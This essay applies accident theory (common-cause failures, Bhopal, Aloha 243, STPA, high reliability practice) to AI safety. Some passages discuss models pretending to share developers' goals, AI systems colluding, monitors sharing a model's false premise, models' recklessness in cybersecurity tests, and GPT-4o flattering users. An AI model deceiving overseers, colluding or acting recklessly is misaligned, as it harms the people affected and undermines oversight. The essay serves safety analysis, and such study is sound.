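A simple model allows for common-cause failures. Let q be the chance that one safeguard fails, and let β (beta) be the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both safeguards. Then:

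chance that both fail ≈ β × q + ((1 − β) × q)²

If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the probability that both safeguards fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. This is almost eleven times what it would be if the failures were independent, and the shared cause accounts for over 90 percent of the joint failures.

A third safeguard would hardly help if the same cause could disable it too. All three would fail together about 1 time in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent. Keeping two safeguards and halving β would reduce joint failures to about 1 in 1,700. The owner would do better to give the two safeguards separate power supplies than to add a third that shares their supply.

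β is hard to measure. An owner who tested both safeguards together 1,000 times would expect about one joint failure, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Designers therefore have to look for shared causes directly, and can miss them. Don Norman, a design specialist, gives the DC-10 airliner as an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and the industry regarded the loss of all three as impossible. In 1989 an engine on one DC-10 burst in flight, and the debris disabled all three systems.

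One safeguard's failure can also cause the next one to fail. The space shuttle *Challenger* relied on pairs of rubber O-rings to seal the joints of its booster rockets. Leveson and colleagues point out that the primary ring's failure led to the backup's failure. Before the launch, managers had been persuaded that the shuttle would survive the cold weather even if the primary ring failed, partly because there was a backup.

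### How extra safeguards can backfire

Scott Sagan, whose study of nuclear weapons accidents supported Perrow, argues that redundancy can raise the risk it is supposed to reduce. He made the case in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after experts responded to the September 11 attacks by urging more guards for American nuclear sites. He describes three ways for this to go wrong:

- **Common-mode error:** an added part brings a new way for everything to fail. One of the extra guards may be working for the attackers.
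- **Social shirking:** people take less care because they expect a colleague to catch the problem.
- **Overcompensation:** people who feel better protected take bigger risks, as the managers did with *Challenger*.

Institutional Investor's *Fail-Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* repeats Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another stops, but any engine can explode and bring the aircraft down. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, and each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping during a flight and a 1 in a million chance of exploding. With one engine, the risk of a crash is about 1,000 in a million. A second engine cuts it to 3 in a million. A third brings no further benefit, and a fourth raises the risk to 4 in a million.

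Shirking has a similar threshold. If one inspector working alone misses 10 percent of faults, two independent inspectors should together miss only 1 percent. The pair does worse than the lone inspector only if shirking raises each one's miss rate above about 32 percent. Such a large drop in care is easier to imagine with ten inspectors than with two.

Most of the evidence for Sagan's argument is of this kind, showing what could happen under certain assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation cannot show how often real sites reach the point where another guard does harm. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, added that new guards might weaken the existing guards' belief that they were valued members of a team. But he concluded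 that such arguments show only that managers need to think carefully about the number of guards, not that adding guards brings no substantial benefit. The engine example supports his conclusion, since the benefit of the first backup far exceeded the harm from the later ones.

### Whether AI alignment methods share weaknesses

AI developers also rely on layers of protection, including alignment methods, which are meant to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether such methods would fail under the same conditions. They begin by calculating that if ten methods each fail 1 time in 10 and are independent, all ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If the failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together 1 time in 10, and nine of the methods add no protection.

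Most real cases lie between these extremes, but even a small overlap greatly raises the chance that all ten methods fail. If a tenth of each method's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten, the formula for common-cause failures puts that chance at about 1 in 100, so the ten together protect no better than a single method with that failure rate.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods fit easily into current training:

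- people score the model's answers;
- another AI scores them;
- a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

All three methods are vulnerable to the same five conditions. A model's abilities may advance suddenly or very far. It may learn early on to pretend that it shares its developers' goals. Emergent misalignment may occur. Judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. The model may behave well in training but generalize badly to new situations. The second and third methods are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems.

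Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that was pretending. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and it does not depend on anyone judging answers. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the only condition that clearly makes both fail is bad generalization. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, or that the two methods work well together.

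Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it consists of reasoned judgements. In their summary, they treat iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but in their discussion they say it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and safety tests, which might catch what training misses. Two methods can share a weakness without failing at the same time, so the comparison doesn't give a value for β. It does give a good reason not to multiply the methods' failure rates as if they were independent. Another reason comes from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, in which the monitors that read Mythos 5's reasoning accepted the same false premise as the model.

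### The Union Carbide factor

Even when every safeguard fails, the result is usually not a catastrophe. Perrow noted that hundreds of chemical plants capable of a catastrophe like Bhopal had operated for decades, yet there had been only one Bhopal. He called this the "Union Carbide factor". In a passage that Gupta quotes, he wrote that Bhopal could hardly have been worse and that such accidents "are hard to arrange".

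According to *Accidents, Normal*, a catastrophe needs a large quantity of toxic or explosive material, and either the right wind or a spark. It also needs people nearby, in homes that let the gas in, who get no warning and don't know the gas is dangerous. The plant's emergency response must also be inadequate. Removing one of these conditions may be enough to prevent a catastrophe. A vapor cloud in Florida could have destroyed a suburb, but it formed at night, when no passing car was there to ignite it. When a dam failed in the Teton valley in Idaho, a few hours' warning kept deaths low.

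Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia had many releases without a catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils* reported that methyl isocyanate had leaked there 28 times between 1980 and 1984. In 1985 the plant released a cloud of a somewhat less toxic gas, and about 100 people went to hospital. Government inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before the 1985 release, but afterwards they called it an accident waiting to happen.

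If four conditions each held 30 percent of the time and were unrelated, all four would coincide in fewer than 1 release in 100. In practice they may be related. Darkness protected the suburb in Florida, but at Bhopal it meant people were asleep when the gas arrived.

The best-known evidence for the Union Carbide factor is a count of 17 American releases that could have been as deadly as Bhopal but killed far fewer people. Perrow writes that the releases happened over 20 years and cites a 1989 article by the journalist Philip Shabecoff. Gupta attributes the figure to a report by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and says it covers the 25 years before 1989. Both accounts probably go back to the same government study. Gupta is more specific, naming the agency and saying that the releases exceeded Bhopal's in both volume and toxicity. Both writers attribute the low death toll partly to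 the releases happening where few people lived.

A record of 17 releases without a catastrophe does little to show that the risk is low. If each release had a chance c of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of 17 without one would be (1 − c)¹⁷. This falls to 5 percent when c is about 16 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the record rules out only values above that. The calculation assumes that the releases were independent and equally dangerous, that the list was complete, and that nobody chose the cases because they had ended well. It also applies only to places like those where the releases occurred. A plant beside a crowded neighborhood could have a much higher c.

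At 17 releases in 25 years, the United States would have about 20 more in the next 30 years. The record is compatible with c being either 1 percent or 16 percent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe among those 20 releases could be about 18 percent or about 96 percent. Using 20 years instead of 25 would raise the rate of releases by a quarter but leave the 16 percent limit on c unchanged.

The record for AI is even shorter. None of the four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests was a catastrophe. Even if all four had been comparable to the American gas releases, which is doubtful, the same calculation would rule out only a conditional risk above 53 percent. AI also differs from gas because an attacker who uses it can choose the most vulnerable target and the worst moment, so the conditions for a catastrophe don't have to coincide by luck, as they do when wind carries gas toward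 people.

### Accidents caused by mistaken knowledge

Perrow traces unavoidable accidents to unexpected combinations of failures. Downer thinks accidents can also be unavoidable because a technical assumption turns out to be wrong, even though people had good grounds for believing it. He calls these epistemic accidents.

His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988, an 18-foot strip of the fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet above Hawaii. The pilots landed, but a flight attendant had been swept out and died. The aircraft's designers had divided its skin into small panels with reinforcing straps between them, so that a tear would stop after 40 inches at most. They also believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time. But tiny cracks around a row of rivets joined almost at once into one crack too long for the straps to stop.

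Boeing had tested these beliefs. It had pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it planned for, without producing a major crack. But the test section was new, properly glued and dry, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and salt water had got between its partly unglued sheets. Boeing also tested the straps by driving blades through the skin, because it expected the worst tears to come from a broken engine. The design, the inspections and the tests all relied on the same ideas about how metal cracks, so they were not the separate safeguards they appeared to be. In the earlier formula, β was high, and no one could have found the shared cause by tracing pipes or cables.

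By Perrow's definitions, this was a component failure accident, because one part failed from a known cause, metal fatigue. Downer objects that Perrow treats such accidents as preventable, and argues that this one was not. That judgement can be doubted, as judgements made in hindsight often can, because the official investigation faulted the airline's maintenance and engineers already knew that metal fatigue could surprise them.

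The two kinds of accident have different effects on p. A particular system accident is unlikely to happen again, and fixing its cause removes one dangerous combination out of perhaps a billion. An epistemic accident is likely to happen again, because every aircraft built on the same mistaken belief has the same weakness. But once investigators find the mistake, engineers can correct it everywhere, and p may drop sharply. Finding it can take more than one accident. Investigators could not work out why a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up over the sea in 1954, and another crashed from the same cause within four months.

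Downer expects epistemic accidents mainly in highly innovative systems, and frontier AI is one. Emergent misalignment fits his account better than Perrow's. Developers had reason to think that training a model to write insecure code would affect mainly its code, but experiments showed that it also affected the model's behavior elsewhere. Other researchers produced the effect in different models, so it wasn't a billion-to-one coincidence, and it changed what researchers believe about training. Subliminal learning similarly overturned the reasonable assumption that lists of numbers could not pass a preference for owls from one model to another. Both were experimental results, not accidents, but a developer who had relied on either assumption could have had an accident without several parts failing together.

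The actual incidents fit less well. The companies that exposed models' reasoning to graders did so by mistake, not because they believed it was safe, and OpenAI had no good reason to assume that its GPT-4o update was free of sycophancy.

The term "epistemic accident" suits cases in which a developer relied on a well-tested belief that turned out to be false. The engineers Downer describes had good reasons for their confidence, after decades of experience with aluminum aircraft. AI developers, however, often admit that they cannot predict how a model will behave in new situations. A company that releases a model despite such a doubt takes a known risk, and if the doubt proves justified, calling the result an epistemic accident would be too generous.

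Aviation became safe partly by learning from such accidents. Downer quotes the head of the American aviation regulator, who told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process". Manufacturers kept using aluminum long after newer materials were available, because switching would have made much of that knowledge useless. AI developers change their training methods far more often. Each change may make some old lessons irrelevant, so p could stay high even if developers learned something from every accident.

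## What to change in a system prone to such accidents

Owners and regulators can decide what to change in a hazardous system without knowing the exact chance of an accident. They can abandon the system, restrict it, remove the hazard, simplify the interactions, loosen the coupling, add safeguards or improve the organization. This order runs roughly from remedies that work whatever goes wrong to those that depend on people foreseeing a problem or handling it well. For example, removing a tank prevents any leak from it, while adding a backup pump helps only in certain emergencies.

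### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

Perrow's policy scheme uses two criteria. The first, net catastrophic potential, covers the harm that system accidents and component failure accidents could do. The second, the cost of alternatives, is what society would pay to get the same benefits another way. According to Ohio University, he sorted technologies into three groups.

| Policy | Catastrophic potential and cost of alternatives | Perrow's examples |
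|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Somewhat lower potential or costlier alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low potential, expensive alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highway safety |

Perrow expected the worst chemical accidents to kill hundreds of people, not thousands, and an economy would struggle to do without the industry's products. He also thought systems in this group partly corrected themselves and that modest efforts could improve them. A nuclear accident could harm far more people, including future generations, and he believed that solar power or safer coal plants could replace reactors. He conceded that closing the reactors would seriously disrupt the economy, and that his weighing of the costs was impressionistic.

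This argument is weakest in its treatment of coal. Perrow's framework leaves out the main harms of burning fossil fuels, such as greenhouse gases and toxic smoke, because they are spread widely and occur in normal operation. If coal replaced nuclear power, counting those harms might move nuclear power out of the group of systems to abandon. Dulac and colleagues add that engineers can't settle how much risk to accept for a given benefit, because the question is partly moral and political.

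The scheme works better for a single practice than for a whole industry. Storing tens of tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC) beside a crowded neighborhood was much more dangerous than running a typical chemical plant, and there were other ways to make the same insecticide. By Perrow's criteria, Union Carbide should have abandoned that practice, even if society was right to tolerate chemical plants.

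Restrictions cost less than abandonment, but someone has to enforce them. Gupta reports that a district magistrate in Bhopal ordered the company to move its MIC storage farther from the population. The company delayed until the magistrate's term ended and the government transferred him. People can also move closer after a plant opens, as they did in Bhopal, where people from the countryside settled nearby hoping to find work.

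### Remove the hazard

From the 1970s, the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued that designers should remove or shrink a hazard instead of adding devices to contain it. This approach, inherently safer design, has four main principles, and MIC illustrates each of them:

- **Minimize:** keep less of the dangerous material. A plant can make MIC continuously and use it at once.
- **Substitute:** use something safer. Union Carbide had earlier made its insecticide by a route that did not involve MIC.
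- **Moderate:** use the material in a less dangerous form. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) lists a 1976 report on a solid compound of MIC that could replace the liquid in making four pesticides, including the one produced at Bhopal.
- **Simplify:** remove unnecessary connections, such as the jumper line between Bhopal's vent pipes.

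Minimizing the amount of MIC on site would have made the greatest difference at Bhopal. According to Gupta, a continuous process could have made MIC storage unnecessary. A leak from the reactor would then have released a few kilograms instead of tens of tonnes, with no effect beyond the plant's boundary. Nobody would have needed to foresee how water might get into a storage tank, or to keep the refrigeration running.

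Such a process was probably within reach before the disaster. By June 1985, DuPont had developed one because it could no longer buy MIC in bulk. The process made MIC gas from methyl formamide and fed it straight into the production of a pesticide. According to the National Research Council, an earlier method of making MIC from methyl formamide, developed by DuPont and a partner, dates to 1976. Companies had little reason to use this chemistry while they could buy or store MIC.

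Other owners moved more slowly. Bayer, which later took over Union Carbide's MIC plant in West Virginia, identified four alternative processes in 2010, a quarter of a century after Bhopal. Regulators can require companies to justify any decision not to use inherently safer design. According to Gupta, Contra Costa County in California was the first authority to do so.

Removing one hazard can leave or create another. Union Carbide's older route to the insecticide avoided MIC but still used phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War. Reducing a stock of material also removes slack. If a pesticide unit uses 500 kilograms of MIC an hour, a tank holding 40 tonnes can supply it for 80 hours, but a pipe holding 5 kilograms can supply it for only 36 seconds. With only the pipe, a fault in the MIC unit would stop the pesticide unit almost at once, and the plant would have more shutdowns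 and start-ups, which carry their own dangers.

The plant is now more tightly coupled by Perrow's criteria. But the coupling mainly threatens production and nearby workers, and the danger to the city has almost disappeared. The owner can recover some slack by storing more of the finished pesticide, which is much safer to keep than MIC.

### Simpler and looser designs

Perrow recommends redesigning some dangerous systems to be more linear and loosely coupled. Leveson and colleagues stress that engineers choose their designs, and they think this option undermines his claim that accidents are inevitable. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals.

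Changes that make a system less prone to such accidents usually make it less efficient. *Accidents, Normal* describes Canada's CANDU reactors as reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. American power companies had scaled up a design from the nuclear navy, whose reactors were smaller and did not have to produce huge amounts of electricity continuously.

Physics limits how much slack a designer can add. Every power reactor's fuel gives off heat for days after a shutdown, so even with a better design that gives the crew more time, they still have to attend to the reactor.

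A designer can also assume that an accident will happen and design the system to keep it from spreading. Ohio University describes the DuPont family's early gunpowder mills, which stood beside a river. Each mill had three thick stone walls, with a thin wooden wall and roof facing the water. When the powder exploded, the debris flew into the river and the neighboring mills survived. The design did not protect anyone inside the mill, and Perrow points out that large modern plants near cities can't easily copy it.

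Paying attention to safety early can shorten development. Leveson and colleagues modeled NASA's program to return people to the Moon. In their model, early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. Trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, because engineers had to redo more work, and it made the design much less safe. This was a model of one program, but it gives managers a reason to question the savings they expect from rushing.

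### Safeguards

Leveson and colleagues rank backups and protective devices among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. Backups work best in loosely coupled systems where parts fail at random. They offer little protection against a design error, which may affect both the original and the backup.

Some safeguards work even if nobody predicted the cause of the accident. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without listing every way the ship might sink. At Bhopal, a working public alarm and advice to residents could have saved lives no matter how the water had entered the tank. But these safeguards only limit the harm, and they need upkeep during the years when nobody uses them.

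### Central control or local discretion

Better management is the most common recommendation after an accident, but it is limited by the conflict Perrow described between central and local control. Suppose one reactor in a chemical plant is overheating. Its operator can see that a cooling valve is sticking and wants to open another. Only the control room staff can see that this would take water from a second reactor. The second reactor may overheat if the operator acts alone, but the first may go into thermal runaway while the operator waits for permission.

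*Accidents, Normal* reports that risky systems usually leaned toward central control, which designers and managers tend to prefer. The advantages of local discretion were neglected, although quick central responses were also useful. Perrow saw no clear solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign. Ohio University concludes that all nuclear plants will be "badly run" in one way or another.

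Leveson and colleagues offer three ways around the dilemma:

1. Designers can separate parts of the system so that a local decision has only local effects. In the example, each reactor would have its own cooling water.
2. Engineers who understand the whole system can work out emergency responses in advance and train operators to use them.
3. Managers can let anyone stop an operation, provided that stopping is safe, as it usually is when a sailor calls off a landing on an aircraft carrier.

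The second method fails when the emergency is new. Operators who broke the rules have sometimes prevented accidents and sometimes caused them, and usually the difference was clear only in hindsight. Authority to stop the process is little help with a reaction that keeps producing heat after the operator stops the feed. Separating the parts is the most dependable answer, but it is also the most expensive once the plant exists. Many existing plants therefore face the dilemma, though engineers could build some plants that avoid it.

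Organizations find it easier to put safety first when the goal is narrow. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program covers only a submarine's watertightness and its ability to recover from flooding. Leveson and colleagues report that in 45 years no submarine in the program was lost to hull failure. They attribute this partly to the lack of commercial competition and of competing goals, since flooding is always a disaster for the mission.

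*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports one loss since the program began, the USS *Scorpion*. The Navy had shortened the submarine's overhaul and dropped safety-critical work to return it to service sooner. A strong safety program can't protect a ship if managers skip the work it requires.

### How STPA works

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. In her view, an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, even if every part works. Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a picture of the system's current state, which Leveson and colleagues call a process model. For example, the crew at Three Mile Island cut the water flow because their picture of the reactor was wrong.

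Analysts use her method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for such problems before an accident. For example, a bank might let an AI agent change the software that processes its payments.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** Customers could lose money or be unable to pay. The hazards that lead to these losses include incorrect records and software that stops processing payments.
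2. **Draw the control structure.** The agent installs changes, engineers supervise the agent, and managers set the rules. The AI developer also has some control, because it updates the model. For each link, the analyst records the commands that go one way and the information that comes back.
3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** An action can be unsafe in four ways, as the table shows.
4. **Explain how each could happen.** The analyst looks for wrong process models, missing information and commands that have no effect, then writes requirements to prevent them.

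| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The agent does not restore the old software while payments are failing |
| Someone takes it when it is dangerous | The agent installs a change that charges customers twice |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent installs a program before the database it needs is ready |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent stops halfway, leaving different versions on different servers |

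In the first example, the agent may leave the faulty software in place because its dashboard counts completed payments but does not check the amounts. An engineer may notice complaints but assume that the agent is already dealing with them. Neither explanation involves a broken part, so an analyst who listed only component failures could miss both. Leveson and colleagues warn that when two controllers share a task, each may think the other is doing it.

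With STPA, analysts can examine only the connections they think to draw, and few would have drawn the one that the subliminal learning experiments revealed. An AI model's process model is also harder to describe than a pressure controller's, because developers can't reliably tell what the AI model has concluded about its surroundings.

In 2025 the safety researcher Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published argument for the safety of an AI agent used inside a developer's company, and found that it could reveal causes that a less structured analysis might miss. Leading developers had by then published safety frameworks that set out dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require, but Mylius noted that none described in detail a structured method for finding hazards. A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when a model needs stronger protections, but not to work out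 how those protections might interfere with one another.

### Remedies for the bank's agent

All seven remedies apply to the bank.

| Remedy | What the bank could do | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Let only people change the payment software | Slower work | Staff use agents without permission |
| Restrict | Use the agent only on internal tools | Fewer benefits | An internal tool turns out to feed the payment system |
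| Remove the hazard | Give the agent no power to delete records or move money | Engineers must do these tasks | Someone grants temporary access and forgets to withdraw it |
| Simplify | Install one change at a time | Fewer releases | A change interacts with one installed months earlier |
| Loosen coupling | Release changes in stages and practice rollback | Urgent fixes take longer | Rollback can't recall money already sent |
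| Add safeguards | Have an unrelated model review each change | Extra computing and false alarms | Both models miss the same fault |
| Improve the organization | Let any engineer stop a release | Some unnecessary stops | Managers discourage people from using the power |

Limiting an agent's permissions is the closest equivalent to keeping a smaller stock of MIC, because it reduces the possible harm whatever the agent's reason for misbehaving. But the limits are easy to get wrong. An agent that can't move money itself may still write software that can, because the payment system runs that software with the payment system's permissions. So the bank needs limits in a separate part of the system that the agent can't change, such as a cap on how much new software can pay out in an hour.

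A staged release also limits the harm, as long as each stage lasts long enough. Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments an hour, and a change corrupts 1 in 1,000 of them. Releasing the change to everyone would corrupt about 100 payments an hour, while trying it first on 1 percent of payments would corrupt about one. But there is a 37 percent chance that the first hour of the trial will include no corrupted payments, so the change will look safe. After three hours, the chance of at least one corrupted payment rises to 95 percent. The trial helps only if the bank checks every payment in it for corruption.

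If the change fixes a security flaw, the delay gives attackers three more hours to exploit it. The bank could use a shorter trial for urgent fixes, but it should decide in advance what counts as urgent. Otherwise, staff may treat every late project as urgent.

Operators need to practice rollback because a saved copy of the old software may not work with data the new software has changed. Kroll and colleagues recommend rehearsing failures and describe "chaos engineering", in which operators deliberately cause faults in a live system to test whether it recovers. A bank would be wise to start with a realistic copy of its system, since a badly planned exercise on the live one could interrupt payments.

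Giving people the authority to stop an AI agent has the same weakness as in a chemical plant, because stopping partway can leave the system in an unsafe state. If an engineer interrupts the agent while it is reorganizing a payment system's database, some records may be in the old format and others in the new one. The agent should therefore work in small steps that each leave the payment system working. An automatic rule can stop a release when errors pass a set level, which matters at night or when the agent works faster than people can follow.

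Requiring a person to approve every change may be less safe than it sounds. An engineer who had to approve 200 changes a day, at two minutes each, would spend nearly seven hours doing so and would probably start approving them without much thought. Kroll and colleagues warn that putting a person "in the loop" can simply shift the blame to that person. If a medical chatbot recommends a harmful combination of drugs, for example, the hospital may blame the nurse who did not catch it. The engineer's time would be better spent reviewing the few changes that rollback can't undo.

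### Changes for the AI developer

The bank can't control how the developer trains the model, so some remedies are up to the developer. One is to make fewer changes to a model at once. Five simultaneous changes form ten pairs, and the changes in any pair might interact. OpenAI suspected this kind of interaction after an update made GPT-4o flatter users.

If separate releases would take too long, the developer can train one version with all five changes and five more that each leave out a different change. Comparing the six can show which change causes a fault, or is at least necessary for it. This requires six training runs instead of one, so it is more practical for short updates than for pretraining. The comparison also reveals only the traits that someone tests for.

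Another remedy is to use graders unrelated to the model in training. A grader built from a different base model is less likely to share the trained model's flaws. However, the best unrelated grader may be less capable and easier to fool. Choosing a grader from another company also does not guarantee independence, because two companies may train their models on much the same data or on the output of each other's models.

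Customers also need some slack when the developer updates a model. If the bank can keep using the old version for a month, it has time to test the new one on its own tasks. But the developer then has to maintain two versions, and any fault in the old one lasts longer.

### High reliability practice at AI companies

In 2018 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that an AI system used in high-risk settings and the people around it must together function as a high reliability organization. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended similar practices to AI developers in 2023, including staged releases and plans for responding to incidents. Their advice still applies, although they gave it before companies commonly let AI agents work on live systems for hours.

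Kroll and colleagues extend this argument to the AI industry, which they say concentrates on the model, through benchmarks, alignment training and filters, while safety depends on the whole system, including the people who build and use it. They also argue that disasters are often foreseeable, because the organizations involved knew of the hazards but did not act, and Bhopal supports this claim. If they are right, a company may gain more from acting on existing warnings than from searching for hidden interactions.

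They go too far in rejecting questions about risk from AI itself as a distraction from how real systems fail. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, the models' own recklessness partly caused the break-ins, and a systems analysis that left out the models' behavior would miss that cause.

Their most practical point is that the effect of dissent depends on whether the company has agreed beforehand that certain concerns will decide the matter. Companies often encourage staff to raise concerns, but engineers did so before the *Challenger* launch and managers went ahead anyway. Appointing an official critic may not help much either, since experiments have found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues know the objections are not sincere. An AI developer could agree beforehand that a specified test result will delay a release unless a named executive overrules the delay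 in writing.

Internet companies already use a version of this rule, called an error budget. A company might promise that its service will be available 99.9 percent of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once failures use up those minutes, engineers can delay new features until the service is stable again. Executives can usually overrule them, but Kroll and colleagues say the culture deliberately discourages this and requires a written review when it happens.

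An error budget works partly because downtime costs the company money and customers. It is less suitable for harm that falls on outsiders or is so serious that no monthly allowance would be acceptable. In those cases, Kroll and colleagues expect pressure to keep to a limit will have to come from outside the company, for example through regulation.
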